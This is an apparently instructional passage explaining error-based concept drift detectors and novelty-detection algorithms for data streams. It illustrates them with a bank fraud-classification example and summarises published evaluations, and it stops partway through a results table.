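According to learning theory, a classifier that keeps learning from the same distribution should make fewer errors over time, or at least no more than before. A significant rise in errors therefore suggests that the distribution has changed. Errors are also easy to monitor. *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) points out that a detector only has to look for a change in the average of one series of numbers, however many features the inputs have. Bayram and colleagues add that error-based detectors react only when performance suffers, so they avoid alarms about harmless changes in the inputs.

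Cerqueira and colleagues divide these detectors into three families. Control charts, which come from factory quality control, set limits around the normal error rate. Sequential analysis adds up small pieces of evidence until the total crosses a threshold. Distribution monitoring compares recent errors with older ones. DDM, Page–Hinkley and ADWIN are well-known examples of the three families, in that order.

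### DDM: limits around the lowest error rate

In 2004, Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method, or DDM. After i predictions, it calculates the error rate so far, p, and the standard deviation of that rate, s:

$$s_i=\sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

DDM stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. Each new label then leads to one of three results:

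1. If p + s is below p_min + 2s_min, the classifier carries on as before.
2. If p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, DDM gives a warning and starts to store examples. It treats the warning as false if the error rate falls back.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, DDM raises an alarm. The classifier then learns a new model from only the examples since the warning.

Suppose the bank's classifier has processed 5,000 payments and all their labels have arrived. It holds nothing, so its error rate is the fraud rate, 2.8%, and s is 0.23 percentage points. The warning limit is therefore 3.27% and the alarm limit 3.50%. The table shows how many more payments DDM needs, in expectation, after each of three changes:

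| | More large payments | Fraud doubles | Fraudsters turn to large payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New error rate | 5.5% | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| Payments until warning | 480 | 460 | 305 |
| Payments until alarm | 1,060 | 1,010 | 655 |
| Fraud rate, large payments | 10% | 18.6% | 30% |
| What the bank should do | Hold nothing | Hold large payments | Hold large payments |

DDM raises an alarm when customers make more large payments, even though the classifier's rule is still right, because large payments are more often fraudulent. It also raises an alarm when fraud doubles and the rule becomes wrong. The alarms in the two cases come 50 payments apart, a difference much smaller than the variation that chance would cause, and none of the alarms shows which change occurred.

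Training a new model after the alarm works well when fraudsters turn to large payments. The 350 payments since the warning include about 70 large ones, 21 of them fraudulent, so the new model should estimate a fraud rate near 30% and hold large payments. When customers merely make more large payments, the new model will probably learn the same rule as the old one, but from 580 payments instead of more than 6,000.

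All three changes are abrupt, but the time between warning and alarm differs because the error rate rises by different amounts. That time would therefore be a misleading measure of how fast these changes are, although the survey by Gama and colleagues suggests using it for this purpose.

DDM also counts every error equally, although a missed fraud costs the bank about 5.7 times as much as a wrongly held payment. After fraudsters turn to large payments, a new rule that holds all large payments cuts the cost of errors by about half. But it raises the error rate from 6.8% to 14.8%, because 70% of large payments are still genuine, so a bank that judged the new rule by its error rate would go back to the old one.

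DDM's limits are less strict than they look because the left side of the comparison already includes one standard deviation. In the example, DDM signals drift when the error rate is only about two standard deviations above its minimum. DDM also repeats the comparison after every label, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with time.

When errors are rare, DDM can raise a false alarm early on. Its calculation relies on a normal approximation that needs more than 30 examples, but there is a 43% chance that the first 30 payments contain no fraud. If DDM starts recording its minimum after 30 payments without fraud, both limits are zero and the first fraud triggers an alarm. The bank should wait to start recording the minimum until it has seen a reasonable number of frauds.

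DDM reacts more slowly after a long stable period because it averages the new errors with more old outcomes. If the increase in large payments came after 50,000 payments instead of 5,000, the alarm would take about 2,900 payments instead of 1,060. RDDM, a later version that Khan and Sadaoui describe, discards old examples for this reason.

In the 2004 experiments by Gama and colleagues, DDM helped most with classifiers flexible enough to learn the new concept. On an artificial stream of coloured blocks, a neural network had a final error rate of 35.1% without DDM and 0.2% with it. A perceptron, which can learn only a straight boundary between classes, made slightly more errors with DDM on three of the eight streams. DDM raised no alarms on census records from a single date, which should have contained no drift.

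### Page–Hinkley: accumulating excess errors

The Page–Hinkley test adds up how far each outcome exceeds the average so far:

$$m_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-\bar x_t-\delta),\qquad PH_T=m_T-\min_{t\le T}m_t$$

Here x is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, x̄ is the average of all outcomes so far, and δ is a small change in the error rate that the bank is willing to ignore. While the error rate is stable, the sum m falls by δ per payment on average, so it stays close to its minimum. If the error rate rises by more than δ, m climbs, and the test raises an alarm when m is more than λ above its minimum.

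The test is a variant of CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which in its usual form measures errors against a fixed reference rate. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, give the expected delay of that form after an abrupt rise of Δe in the error rate:

$$\text{expected delay}\approx\frac{\lambda}{\Delta e-\delta}$$

With λ = 20 and δ = 0.005, CUSUM would detect the rise to 5.5% after about 910 payments (20/0.022) and the rise to 6.8% after about 570 (20/0.035). Page–Hinkley would take slightly longer, about 1,020 and 610 payments, because the new errors also raise the average it compares them with.

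Doubling λ doubles the delay, but the expected time between false alarms grows exponentially with λ. A modest increase in the threshold can therefore prevent most false alarms while keeping the delay tolerable. Unlike DDM, Page–Hinkley doesn't require outcomes of 0 and 1, so the bank could use it to monitor the cost of each decision instead.

### ADWIN: a window that adjusts its own length

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window W of recent outcomes and lets it grow as long as the error rate looks stable. It tries many ways to cut the window into an older part, W₀, and a newer part, W₁. If their averages differ by more than a limit ε for any cut, ADWIN reports a change and drops the older part. The survey by Gama and colleagues gives the limit as:

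$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4|W|}{\delta}},\qquad m=\frac{2}{1/|W_0|+1/|W_1|}$$

In ADWIN, δ instead stands for a confidence setting, with a suggested value of 0.2. Lower values make false alarms rarer but detection slower. The window replaces DDM's ever-growing history, and the user doesn't have to choose its length. ADWIN stores a compressed summary of the window, so its memory use grows only with the logarithm of the window's length. DDM and Page–Hinkley store only a few numbers.

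The limit is very conservative when errors are rare. With 5,000 payments before a change and 5,000 after it, ε is 3.5 percentage points, so a rise from 2.8% to 5.5% is too small to detect. More payments after the change don't help, because the limit stays above 2.7 points while the older part contains only 5,000. The rise to 6.8% would trigger an alarm after about 3,000 payments, compared with 655 for DDM. The original definition of ADWIN uses half this value of m, which makes the limit even higher.

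This is because the formula allows for outcomes that vary as much as possible, as they would with a 50% error rate. Software implementations commonly use a tighter limit based on the observed variance, so they detect change much faster in a problem like fraud.

False-alarm rates differ widely between detectors in tests of real implementations. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) ran several detectors on 2,500 examples without drift. ADWIN raised a false alarm in 0.9% of runs, DDM in 9.2% and Page–Hinkley in more than 89%. After an abrupt change, ADWIN took 27 examples on average to detect it, and DDM took 405. The change must have been large for ADWIN to react so quickly, so delays are likely to be longer when the error rate rises by only a few percentage points.

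### Classifiers that recover before the alarm

All the calculations above assume that the classifier stays the same until the alarm. If it learns from each new label, its error rate may return to normal before a detector has gathered enough evidence. For example, if the error rate recovers within 300 payments of rising to 6.8%, the CUSUM total reaches only about 10.5 (300 × 0.035), well short of the threshold of 20.

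Minato and colleagues demonstrated this with an adaptive random forest, a group of continuously learning decision trees that replaces a tree when that tree's ADWIN detector detects a change. They monitored the forest's errors with CUSUM at a threshold of 25. CUSUM missed every change that raised the error rate by less than 11 percentage points, because the signal was weak. It missed only 8% of changes of about 33 points but 96% of changes of 50 points, because the forest recovered faster from larger changes. Ordinary learning by the existing trees removed 98.6% of the excess errors.

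A bank that wants to know when fraudsters change tactics could run an unchanged copy of its classifier alongside the one that keeps learning, and monitor the copy's errors. A bank that only wants accurate predictions may not need this.

### When errors and real drift come apart

The error rate can rise without real drift, as in the earlier example of the payment stream. Real drift can also occur without raising the error rate. Suppose fraud among large payments rises from 10% to 13%, while fraud among small payments falls from 1% to 0.25%. Both posteriors have changed, but the overall fraud rate is still 2.8% (0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 13%), and so is the error rate of a classifier that holds no payments.

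That change is harmless because both rates stay below the bank's threshold of 15%. If fraud among large payments instead rises to 19% while their share of the stream falls from 20% to 10%, the error rate is again 2.8% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 19%), but the bank should now hold every large payment. Tracking the error rate for large payments separately would reveal this change. Monitoring costs instead of errors would not, since the classifier misses as many frauds as before.

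Hinder and colleagues proved that such mismatches are possible for any type of classifier with limited flexibility. They used a counting argument to show that errors can stay the same when the posterior changes. Suppose payments come in nine equally common sizes, and the classifier can only choose a cut-off and hold everything above it. There are ten possible cut-offs, including those that hold everything or nothing, and between zero and nine sizes can be misclassified, so there are at most 100 combinations of a best rule and its number of errors. But there are 512 (2⁹) ways to label the nine sizes as fraudulent or genuine, so some different labellings must share the same best rule and number of errors. For example, if all payments of the third size are fraudulent and later all those of the fifth size are instead, the best rule is still to hold nothing and it still misclassifies one size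 in nine, even though the posterior has changed completely for those two sizes.

Virtual drift alone can change which rule is best if the classifier is too simple to represent the true rule. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* gives an example that can be adapted to payments. Suppose fraud occurs only in large online payments and small shop payments. A linear classifier can't learn both patterns. If payments are all online at first and later all in shops, the classifier must switch from holding large payments to holding small ones, although the true rule never changed. A decision tree could learn both patterns and keep them.

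The same paper shows that monitoring errors is justified if the lowest achievable error rate stays constant and the learning method finds the best model given enough data. Under these conditions, the old model's error rises if and only if retraining would help. The payment stream violates the first condition when customers make more large payments, because the lowest achievable error rate rises from 2.8% to 5.5%. In experiments with eight types of classifier, virtual drift lowered accuracy in almost every case, although the labelling rule stayed the same.

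A universal drift detector would work for every possible stream given enough data. Such detectors exist for changes in P(X) or in the joint distribution, but Hinder and colleagues conclude that none exists for real drift. This is because real drift is a dependence between labels and time given the inputs, and statisticians have proved that no test for such conditional dependence works in general. A test can still work if the bank can make assumptions about its data. Hinder and colleagues recommend a classifier flexible enough to learn every concept likely to occur, but simple enough to learn quickly. They also suggest finding possible change points with a detector that compares distributions, then using labels to test whether the posterior changed there.

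Their experiments show the problem in practice. They built streams from six blocks of 250 examples, with real drift at only one boundary and virtual drift at several others, and recorded when each learning system's detector triggered a reset. They scored the alarms for real drift with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of changes found. A detector that perfectly identified every distribution change would score only 0.33, because it would also react to virtual drift. A nearest-neighbour classifier with DDM scored between 0.17 and 0.19 on five of the six data sets. On electricity prices, it raised alarms in more than five of the seven half-blocks that contained no change.

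KSWIN, which applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to errors, did better when it monitored a single set of decision rules. It scored 0.73 on electricity prices and 0.99 on the coloured blocks but close to zero on another artificial stream. Blocks of 250 examples are short for these methods, which may explain some missed changes but not the frequent false alarms. Oda also found that error-based detectors still reacted to pure virtual drift after they were tuned to avoid false alarms.

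In their survey, Hinder and colleagues therefore consider error-based detection generally unsuitable for monitoring. That conclusion is too strong for a bank whose main concern is real drift that leaves payment sizes unchanged, because only labels can reveal such drift. An alarm from DDM justifies an investigation but doesn't establish that the fraud rule has changed.

### A comparison of 15 methods

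In June 2026, Khan and Sadaoui published an evaluation of 15 methods: five control charts, six window-based detectors and four ensembles, which combine several classifiers. They did not test DDM or Page–Hinkley. One of the window-based detectors, D3, compares inputs instead of errors.

They used six artificial streams of 40,000 examples, three with sudden drift and three with gradual drift. Each stream changed three times, and each gradual change lasted 1,000 examples. Two real streams contained electricity prices and network traffic. After each alarm, the classifier learned from the most recent examples. The table gives the average AUROC of the resulting predictions for selected methods with Hoeffding trees, a type of decision tree that learns one example at a time:

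| Method | How it works | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Real streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTDD | Compares old and recent errors with Fisher's exact test | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| EWMA | Gives recent errors more weight in the average | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| EDDM | Measures the distance between errors | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| KSWIN | Compares windows of errors with the KS test | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
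| ADWIN | Cuts an adaptive window | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| ARF | Adaptive random forest | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| AWE | Weights classifiers by recent accuracy | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| AUE | As AWE, but also updates the classifiers | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| DWM | Changes weights after each prediction | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The figure of 0.79 for AUE is the average of its three scores under gradual drift, which the paper gives as 0.72.

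The adaptive random forest performed best under both sudden and gradual drift, and AUE performed best on the real streams. Among the single detectors, FTDD scored highest under sudden drift. Under gradual drift, EWMA, EDDM, ADWIN, D3 and two other window-based methods tied for first at 0.60, but the weakest detector scored 0.58, so the ranking means little. With naive Bayes, a simpler classifier, all six window-based detectors averaged 0.55 under both kinds of drift.

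FTDD's lead also depended on the stream. It scored 0.78 on one artificial stream where no other single detector exceeded 0.56, but it came last on another. Many of the other scores were close to 0.50, no better than chance, on streams without noise. The classifiers had evidently failed to adapt, perhaps because the window held only 50 examples. This could happen even after a perfectly timed alarm.

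These results measure prediction accuracy, not false alarms or detection delay, so they don't help a bank much in choosing a detector for monitoring. The ensembles' high scores show the value of combining and updating classifiers. The experiments by Minato and colleagues suggest that a forest which adapts this well may even make changes harder to notice from outside.

### What late labels do to error monitoring

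Error-based detectors count labelled payments, so label delay adds directly to their detection delay. Suppose the bank processes 1,000 payments a day and labels take 30 days. When fraudsters turn to large payments, the bank processes the 655 payments that DDM needs in less than a day, but the alarm comes a month later. By then, the bank has let through about 1,800 large frauds that it should have held (30,000 × 20% × 30%). Cerqueira and colleagues call performance monitoring impractical when labels take this long, while Gama and colleagues, in their survey, treat late labels as a delay that leaves the basic procedure unchanged. The procedure still works for the bank, but it detects a change too late to prevent most of the early losses. Retraining at the alarm also relies on month-old payments, and fraudsters may have changed tactics again.

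Uneven label delays can cause false alarms too. A complaint may reveal a fraud within ten days, while the bank may consider a payment genuine only after 60 days without one. If the number of payments has doubled in between, the labels that arrive today include frauds from the busier period and genuine payments from the quieter one. The measured fraud rate rises from 2.8% to about 5.4%, although only the volume has changed. The bank can prevent this by waiting 60 days before adding each day's labelled payments to the detector in their original order, but every alarm is then at least 60 days late.

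A faster option is to pay investigators to label a small random sample straight away. At 100 payments a day, DDM would have its 655 labels in about a week, if the bank already had a baseline from similar samples. The sample must be random, since checking only suspicious payments would inflate the measured fraud rate.

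## Recognising a new class in the stream

A classifier cannot predict a class that was missing from its training data. If a bank's classifier has learned only "genuine" and "card fraud", it will assign every wallet scam to one of these classes until someone labels examples of the scam and retrains it. If labels take 30 days to arrive, these errors will continue for at least a month. Novelty detection is meant to find the new class sooner by looking for groups of inputs that resemble each other but not the training data.

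Most methods work in two phases. In the offline phase, the algorithm learns a model of the known classes from labelled data. In the online phase, it assigns each new input to a known class if the input fits one, and otherwise puts it in a buffer of unknown inputs. Once the buffer holds enough inputs, the algorithm searches them for groups. Gaudreault's *Detecting Novel Concepts in Data Streams* (2026) reviewed more than 150 papers and found that most methods still rely on clustering, which groups similar inputs without using labels.

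### Classes, patterns and outliers

A novel class is a true label that was absent from training, whether or not any algorithm detects it. A novelty pattern is a group of similar unknown inputs that an algorithm has found. It may correspond to a novel class, but it can also come from noise or from a change in a known class, as de Faria, Carvalho and Gama (2015) note in *MINAS*. An outlier is an unfamiliar input with no others like it.

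If one customer makes a wallet payment of 4,000 euros at four in the morning, that payment is an outlier. If 40 customers make similar payments within a week, the payments form a novelty pattern. They belong to a novel class if investigators find that criminals tricked the customers. If the customers were buying concert tickets, the payments are genuine and no new class has appeared.

Gaudreault requires a novelty detector to recognise both that an input lies outside the known classes and that a set of such inputs forms a cohesive group. An OOD detector only has to do the first. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "cohesive", so each algorithm has its own rule for how tight and how large a group must be.

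### OLINDDA: one boundary around all familiar data

Spinosa, Carvalho and Gama (2007), in *Olindda*, proposed one of the earliest methods that looks for both drift and new classes. The name stands for OnLIne Novelty and Drift Detection Algorithm. It treats all familiar data as a single "normal" class, and Spinosa, de Carvalho and Gama (2009), in *Novelty detection with application to data streams*, present it as an extension of single-class classification. As Gaudreault describes it, the algorithm has four steps:

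1. Divide the normal data into clusters with k-means, a method that assigns each example to the nearest of k central points. Draw the boundary of the model using the greatest distance between an example and its cluster's centre.
2. Accept new inputs inside the boundary as normal and put the others in the buffer.
3. Run k-means on the buffer from time to time and keep the clusters that pass a test of tightness.
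4. Measure how far each remaining cluster lies from the centre of the whole normal model. If it is closer than the farthest normal cluster, treat it as drift. Otherwise, report a new class.

The test in step 3 compares the average distance between a cluster's members and its centre with the same average for normal clusters. Gaudreault writes that a cluster passes if its average is higher, which is probably a mistake, because a loose cluster is weaker evidence of a new class than a tight one.

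Step 4 can go wrong when the normal data have gaps. Suppose the bank describes payments by two features on comparable scales, and its normal model has two clusters, everyday purchases centred at (−3, 0) and rent payments at (3, 0). Both clusters lie 3 units from the model's centre at (0, 0). A new cluster at (0, 2) is only 2 units from the centre, so OLINDDA treats it as drift, although it is 3.6 units from either known cluster. A cluster at (3.5, 0) counts as a new class, although it is half a unit from the rent payments. The rule works best when the normal data fill a compact, roughly round region.

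Accounts differ on what OLINDDA does after it detects a new class. According to Gaudreault, it updates its model after drift but does not add new classes to it, so it reports the same class as new each time the class appears. De Faria and colleagues describe algorithms of this type, including the 2009 version of OLINDDA, as keeping three sets of clusters, for normal data, extensions of normal data and novelties. These algorithms assign a new input to the set that contains the nearest cluster, but they cannot distinguish one new class from another.

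### ECSMiner: comparing two sets of neighbours

A bank usually has several known classes, and Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009) designed ECSMiner for this situation in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*. They use a decision tree to show why ordinary classifiers fail. A tree divides the whole input space into regions and gives each region a class, even where parts of the region contained no training data. A new class that appears in one of these empty parts therefore gets an existing label. ECSMiner avoids this by also storing the boundary of the training data.

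It assumes that members of a class are close to one another, which Masud and colleagues call cohesion, and far from other classes, which they call separation. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the labelled data into equal chunks, train one classifier on each, and let this ensemble classify new inputs by majority vote.
2. Put inputs that fall outside the boundary of the training data in a buffer.
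3. Remove buffered inputs that are too old or that an updated ensemble now recognises.
4. Once the buffer holds at least q inputs, compare each one with its nearest neighbours in the buffer and in every known class.
5. Report a new class if more than q inputs are closer to their buffered neighbours than to any known class.
6. When enough labels have arrived to fill a chunk, train another classifier on it. Discard whichever classifier makes the most errors on that chunk.

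The comparison in step 4 uses a score called the q-neighbourhood silhouette coefficient:

$$\text{q-NSC}(x)=\frac{\bar D_{\min}(x)-\bar D_{\text{out}}(x)}{\max\big(\bar D_{\min}(x),\,\bar D_{\text{out}}(x)\big)}$$

Here $\bar D_{\text{out}}$ is the average distance from x to its q nearest neighbours in the buffer. The algorithm also averages the distance from x to the q nearest members of each known class, and $\bar D_{\min}$ is the smallest of these averages. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value is evidence for a new class.

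Suppose a wallet payment has an average distance of 0.5 to its buffered neighbours and 2.0 to the nearest known class. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5)/2.0 = 0.75, so it supports a new class. Another payment, with average distances of 1.2 and 0.8 respectively, has a score of (0.8 − 1.2)/1.2, or about −0.33, because it is closer to a known class than to its buffered neighbours.

The score depends on the ratio of the two distances, not their size. Distances of 0.05 and 0.2 also give 0.75, even though the payment is very close to a known class. The boundary in step 2 has to keep such inputs out of the buffer if they are familiar.

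A larger q protects against false alarms from small groups that form by chance, but it delays the discovery of rare classes. Suppose q is 5, but the buffer holds only three similar scams besides the one being scored. If they are 0.5 away and the next two inputs are 5 away, the average distance is 2.3. With the known class still at 2.0, the score falls from 0.75 to −0.13.

### How long ECSMiner can wait

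Masud and colleagues set two time limits, both measured in numbers of inputs. T_l is the delay before an input's true label arrives, and T_c is the longest the algorithm may wait before it classifies the input. T_c must be shorter than T_l, because otherwise the algorithm could wait for the true label.

If the bank processes 1,000 payments a day and labels take 30 days, T_l is 30,000 payments. If 1% of payments are wallet scams, about ten arrive each day. With q = 20, ECSMiner needs at least 21 scams with positive scores, which takes just over two days. If T_c is one day, the bank must decide on the earliest scams before the group is large enough. If the buffer also discards inputs after a day, it holds about ten scams at a time and almost never reaches 21, however long the scam continues.

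A T_c of three days would solve this, but few customers would accept such a long payment delay. The bank could instead let payments through and use the buffer only to alert its investigators. This would not stop the first scams, but it could reveal the new class weeks before the labels arrive.

The algorithm must also keep recognising the new class without labels for at least T_l after the first example arrives. It can start collecting labelled examples of the class only after that delay, and it must fill a whole chunk before it trains a classifier that includes the class.

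ECSMiner has no separate rule for telling drift from a new class. Masud and colleagues state that it filters out outliers caused by drift or noise, and updating the ensemble does remove some of them. But the update depends on labels that arrive after a delay of T_l. If a known class moves quickly to a new region, its members can form a cohesive group in the buffer long before the ensemble is updated. Gaudreault therefore concludes that ECSMiner reports both drift and new classes as novelties.

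### MINAS: extending the nearest class

MINAS, short for MultIclass learNing Algorithm for data Streams, does have a rule for this decision, and it can run without any labels after the offline phase. De Faria and colleagues start by clustering the training examples of each class separately. They store each cluster as a micro-cluster, a summary made up of the number of examples N, their sum LS, the sum of their squares SS and the time of the latest one. For a single feature, the centre and spread follow from the first three:

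$$\text{centre}=\frac{LS}{N},\qquad \text{spread}=\sqrt{\frac{SS}{N}-\left(\frac{LS}{N}\right)^2}$$

Three payments of 1, 2 and 3 give N = 3, LS = 6 and SS = 14, so the centre is 2 and the spread is 0.82. If another payment of 2 arrives, the totals become 4, 8 and 18, the centre stays at 2 and the spread falls to 0.71. The algorithm can update a micro-cluster this way without storing the payments.

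In the online phase, MINAS handles each input as follows:

1. Find the nearest micro-cluster. If the input lies within its radius, assign the input to that micro-cluster's class.
2. Otherwise, mark the input as unknown and put it in the buffer.
3. When the buffer is large enough, cluster its contents. Keep clusters that have a minimum number of members and a positive silhouette score, which means that members are closer to one another than to existing groups.
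4. Measure the distance from each remaining cluster to the nearest micro-cluster in the model. If it is below a threshold, treat the cluster as an extension of that class. If not, report a novelty pattern.
5. Add the cluster to the model in either case, so that it can classify later inputs.

MINAS calculates the threshold automatically. If the threshold is 1.5, a cluster 1.2 units from the nearest genuine payments becomes an extension of the genuine class, and a cluster 3 units away becomes a novelty pattern. Unlike OLINDDA, MINAS would recognise the cluster in the gap between everyday purchases and rent payments as new, because it measures the distance to the nearest known group instead of to the overall centre.

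Since each extension becomes part of the model, a class can move far in small steps. If genuine payments shift by 6 units in steps of 1.2, MINAS can still label them genuine, but if they shift by 6 units at once, it reports a new class. Whether it labels a change as drift or novelty therefore depends partly on how fast the change happens. The same rule can also make MINAS miss fraud, because a new scam that starts 1.2 units from genuine payments becomes part of the genuine class.

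| | OLINDDA | ECSMiner | MINAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | One | Several | Several |
| Sign of drift | The new cluster lies within the overall extent of the normal model | No separate rule | The new cluster lies close to a known micro-cluster |
| Can separate several new classes without labels | No | No | Yes |
| Labels needed after the offline phase | None | All, after a delay | None |

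De Faria and colleagues also offer MINAS-AL, a version for cases where someone can label a few examples. That person labels the examples at the centres of new micro-clusters. This suits a bank better than fully automatic labelling, because mistakenly extending the genuine class could be expensive and an investigator can check a few payments cheaply.

### Mistakes that distance rules make

These algorithms use distance as evidence about labels, but that evidence can be misleading. Suppose customers adopt mobile wallets and their payments form a tight cluster far from all card payments. If every wallet payment is genuine, a known class has expanded into a new region, but if they are all scams, a new class has appeared. The inputs could be the same in both cases, so no rule based on distance alone can distinguish them, but a few labels can. If at least half the payments in a large cluster were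 scams, a random sample of ten would contain only genuine payments less than 0.1% of the time.

One class can also produce several novelty patterns. Criminals might begin a scam with a small test payment and follow it with a large transfer, so its payments form two groups. The bank may then open two investigations into one scam. Splitting can also prevent detection. If a group must contain at least 20 payments to count as a new class, 30 scam payments split into three groups of ten would be missed.

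Two new classes can also appear at once, as when two scams start in the same week. De Faria and colleagues point out that algorithms like ECSMiner label both as "novel" and cannot distinguish them until true labels arrive.

Instances of a new class that fall within the boundary of the training data never reach the buffer. If scams look like ordinary large card payments, for example, the algorithm gives them an existing label. A larger buffer or a longer wait doesn't help. When only some of the scams look unusual, the buffer will contain only those, so a bank that studied them would get a misleading picture of the scam. Masud and colleagues name credit card fraud as an application, but even the known classes in that application don't meet their assumption that classes are well separated.

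An algorithm may report a returning class as new because it has discarded what it learned about that class. Masud and colleagues define an existing class as one that at least one classifier in the current ensemble was trained on. If a scam stops for long enough, newer classifiers may replace every one trained on it, and ECSMiner will report it as novel when it returns. MINAS moves unused micro-clusters to a "sleep" memory and can recover them later, but this still fails if the scam has changed too much in the meantime. Discarding old patterns is useful when they are obsolete, so any limit on memory involves a compromise.

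Finally, the members of a class may arrive too rarely to form a group before the buffer discards them. Gaudreault calls this problem "concept scarcity" and knew of no method designed specifically to solve it. Criminals could exploit this by making only a few payments a day.

### Measuring success

Two error rates are common in this field. M_new is the share of inputs from novel classes that an algorithm assigns to known classes, and F_new is the share of inputs from known classes that it treats as novel. Gaudreault and Branco proposed an evaluation framework in 2025 that combines them into one score, which Gaudreault's thesis also uses. With equal weight on both errors, it is the harmonic mean of the two success rates:

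$$M_1=\frac{2\,(1-M_{\text{new}})(1-F_{\text{new}})}{(1-M_{\text{new}})+(1-F_{\text{new}})}$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are wallet scams. An algorithm flags 60 of them as novel, but also flags 1,485 of the 9,900 familiar payments. M_new is 40%, F_new is 15%, and M₁ is 2 × 0.60 × 0.85/1.45, or 0.70, even though only 60 of the 1,545 flags, less than 4%, are correct. A large known class cannot dominate M₁, which is an advantage, but for the same reason M₁ is a poor measure of the investigators' workload.

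M₁ also ignores whether the algorithm separates one novel class from another. For this, Gaudreault and Branco use adjusted mutual information, or AMI, which measures how much an input's assigned group reveals about its true class:

$$\text{AMI}=\frac{MI-E[MI]}{\text{mean}\big(H(U),H(V)\big)-E[MI]}$$

U divides the inputs into their true classes, and V divides them into the algorithm's groups. MI is the information the two divisions share, E[MI] is the amount expected by chance, and H measures how varied each division is. A perfect match scores 1, and random grouping scores about 0.

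AMI penalises unnecessary splitting. An older measure matches each novelty pattern to the true class most common within it and counts the errors. An algorithm that put every unknown payment in its own pattern would make no errors by that measure, although its output would be useless. In Gaudreault's experiments, many results with an AMI near 0 scored between 0.4 and 1 on a version of the older measure where 1 is perfect.

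The framework adds a measure called time to detection, the number of inputs from a novel class that arrive before the algorithm first reports one of them as part of a novelty pattern. Inputs from other classes are not counted, so if 1% of payments are wallet scams, a time to detection of 100 means 10,000 payments, or ten days at 1,000 a day. A related measure, time to classification, tracks how long inputs of each class remain marked as unknown later in the stream.

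### How the design of a test stream affects scores

Researchers often build test streams from ordinary data sets by choosing which classes to hide and when to reveal them. Gaudreault and Branco identified four choices that can change the results:

- the time between the appearances of novel classes
- the share of known-class examples used in the offline phase
- the share of classes that are known at the start
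- whether examples of a class arrive in long runs or scattered through the stream

They call the last one concept sparsity, although, confusingly, higher values of their setting produce longer runs.

They varied these settings one at a time in more than 1,300 experiments on 24 data sets. Besides MINAS and ECSMiner, they tested ECSMinerWF, a version of ECSMiner without label feedback, and ECHO, which requests labels only when its confidence is low. The table shows the average change in M₁ on the data sets with two classes:

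| Change to the stream | MINAS | ECHO | ECSMiner | ECSMinerWF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delay before the novel class appears | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.14 |
| 80% of known examples used offline, instead of 20% | +0.07 | +0.04 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| Classes arrive in very long runs | +0.03 | +0.07 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

The experiments measured each algorithm against its own baseline, so they do not directly show which rankings changed. But the changes in score are large enough to reverse a ranking. Using more data offline changed the difference between the average scores of MINAS and ECSMiner by 0.30 in favour of MINAS. If ECSMiner had led by less than that in the original streams, MINAS would have overtaken it.

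On data sets with more than two classes, the share of known classes had the largest effect on AMI. Raising it from 20% to 60% improved ECHO's score by 0.21 but MINAS's by only 0.01. Long runs helped most algorithms on two-class data but lowered M₁ for three of the four on these data sets. A setting that makes novelty detection easier in one case may therefore not do so in another.

Detection times can change even more. On one two-class data set, ECSMiner needed 2,989 examples of the novel class to detect it when the offline phase used 20% of the known examples, and 13,898 when it used 80%. Two papers that use the same data set may therefore have tested quite different problems. A bank choosing an algorithm should build its test stream with realistic gaps, known classes and arrival patterns.

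### CASCADE: supervised classifiers with an unlabelled stream

Gaudreault's own algorithm, CASCADE, combines accurate supervised classifiers with clustering. Like MINAS, it needs labels only in the offline phase. It works in six steps:

1. Train a separate classifier for each known class to distinguish its members from everything else.
2. Give each classifier a threshold that its estimated probability must reach before it accepts an input.
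3. If at least one classifier accepts the input, let another classifier choose the final class from the input's features and all the probabilities. If none accepts it, put it in the buffer.
4. When the buffer is large enough, describe each unknown input by the classifiers' probabilities, its distances to the centres of known classes, and a compressed version of its features.
5. Cluster these descriptions and keep every cluster above a minimum size as a novelty pattern.
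6. Train a new classifier for each pattern, with its members as positive examples and known classes as negative ones.

One way to set the thresholds is a weighted version of the Youden index, where w is the importance of avoiding false acceptances:

$$J_w=\text{TPR}+w\,(1-\text{FPR})$$

TPR is the share of the class's own members that the classifier accepts, and FPR is the share of other inputs that it wrongly accepts. Suppose a low threshold gives a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%, while a high one gives 80% and 1%. The low threshold scores higher when w is 1 (1.85 against 1.79), but the high one scores higher when w is 3 (3.77 against 3.65). The high threshold lets fewer scams pass as familiar payments but sends more familiar payments to the buffer.

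The alternative threshold is the classifier's average probability over the training data. For a well-calibrated classifier, this average equals the class's share of the data. A class that makes up 1% of training examples would get a threshold of about 1%, so its classifier could easily accept unfamiliar inputs. The weighted index seems safer for rare classes such as fraud.

CASCADE does not distinguish an extension of a known class from a new class. Every large enough cluster in the buffer becomes a new class, so if genuine wallet payments form such a cluster, they will get their own class. The design allows updating the existing classifiers to follow drift, but Gaudreault left this out of the experiments because it usually made performance worse.

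The tests used 11 data sets, including three of network intrusions and a version of INSECTS with abrupt drift. About 55% of the classes were known, and 30% of the data went to the offline phase. Gaudreault tuned every algorithm on the offline data alone, with only four combinations of settings for CASCADE and 72 for MINAS. The table gives the average results:

| Algorithm | Labels during the stream | M₁ | AMI | Novel classes detected, out of 26 | Average time to detection |
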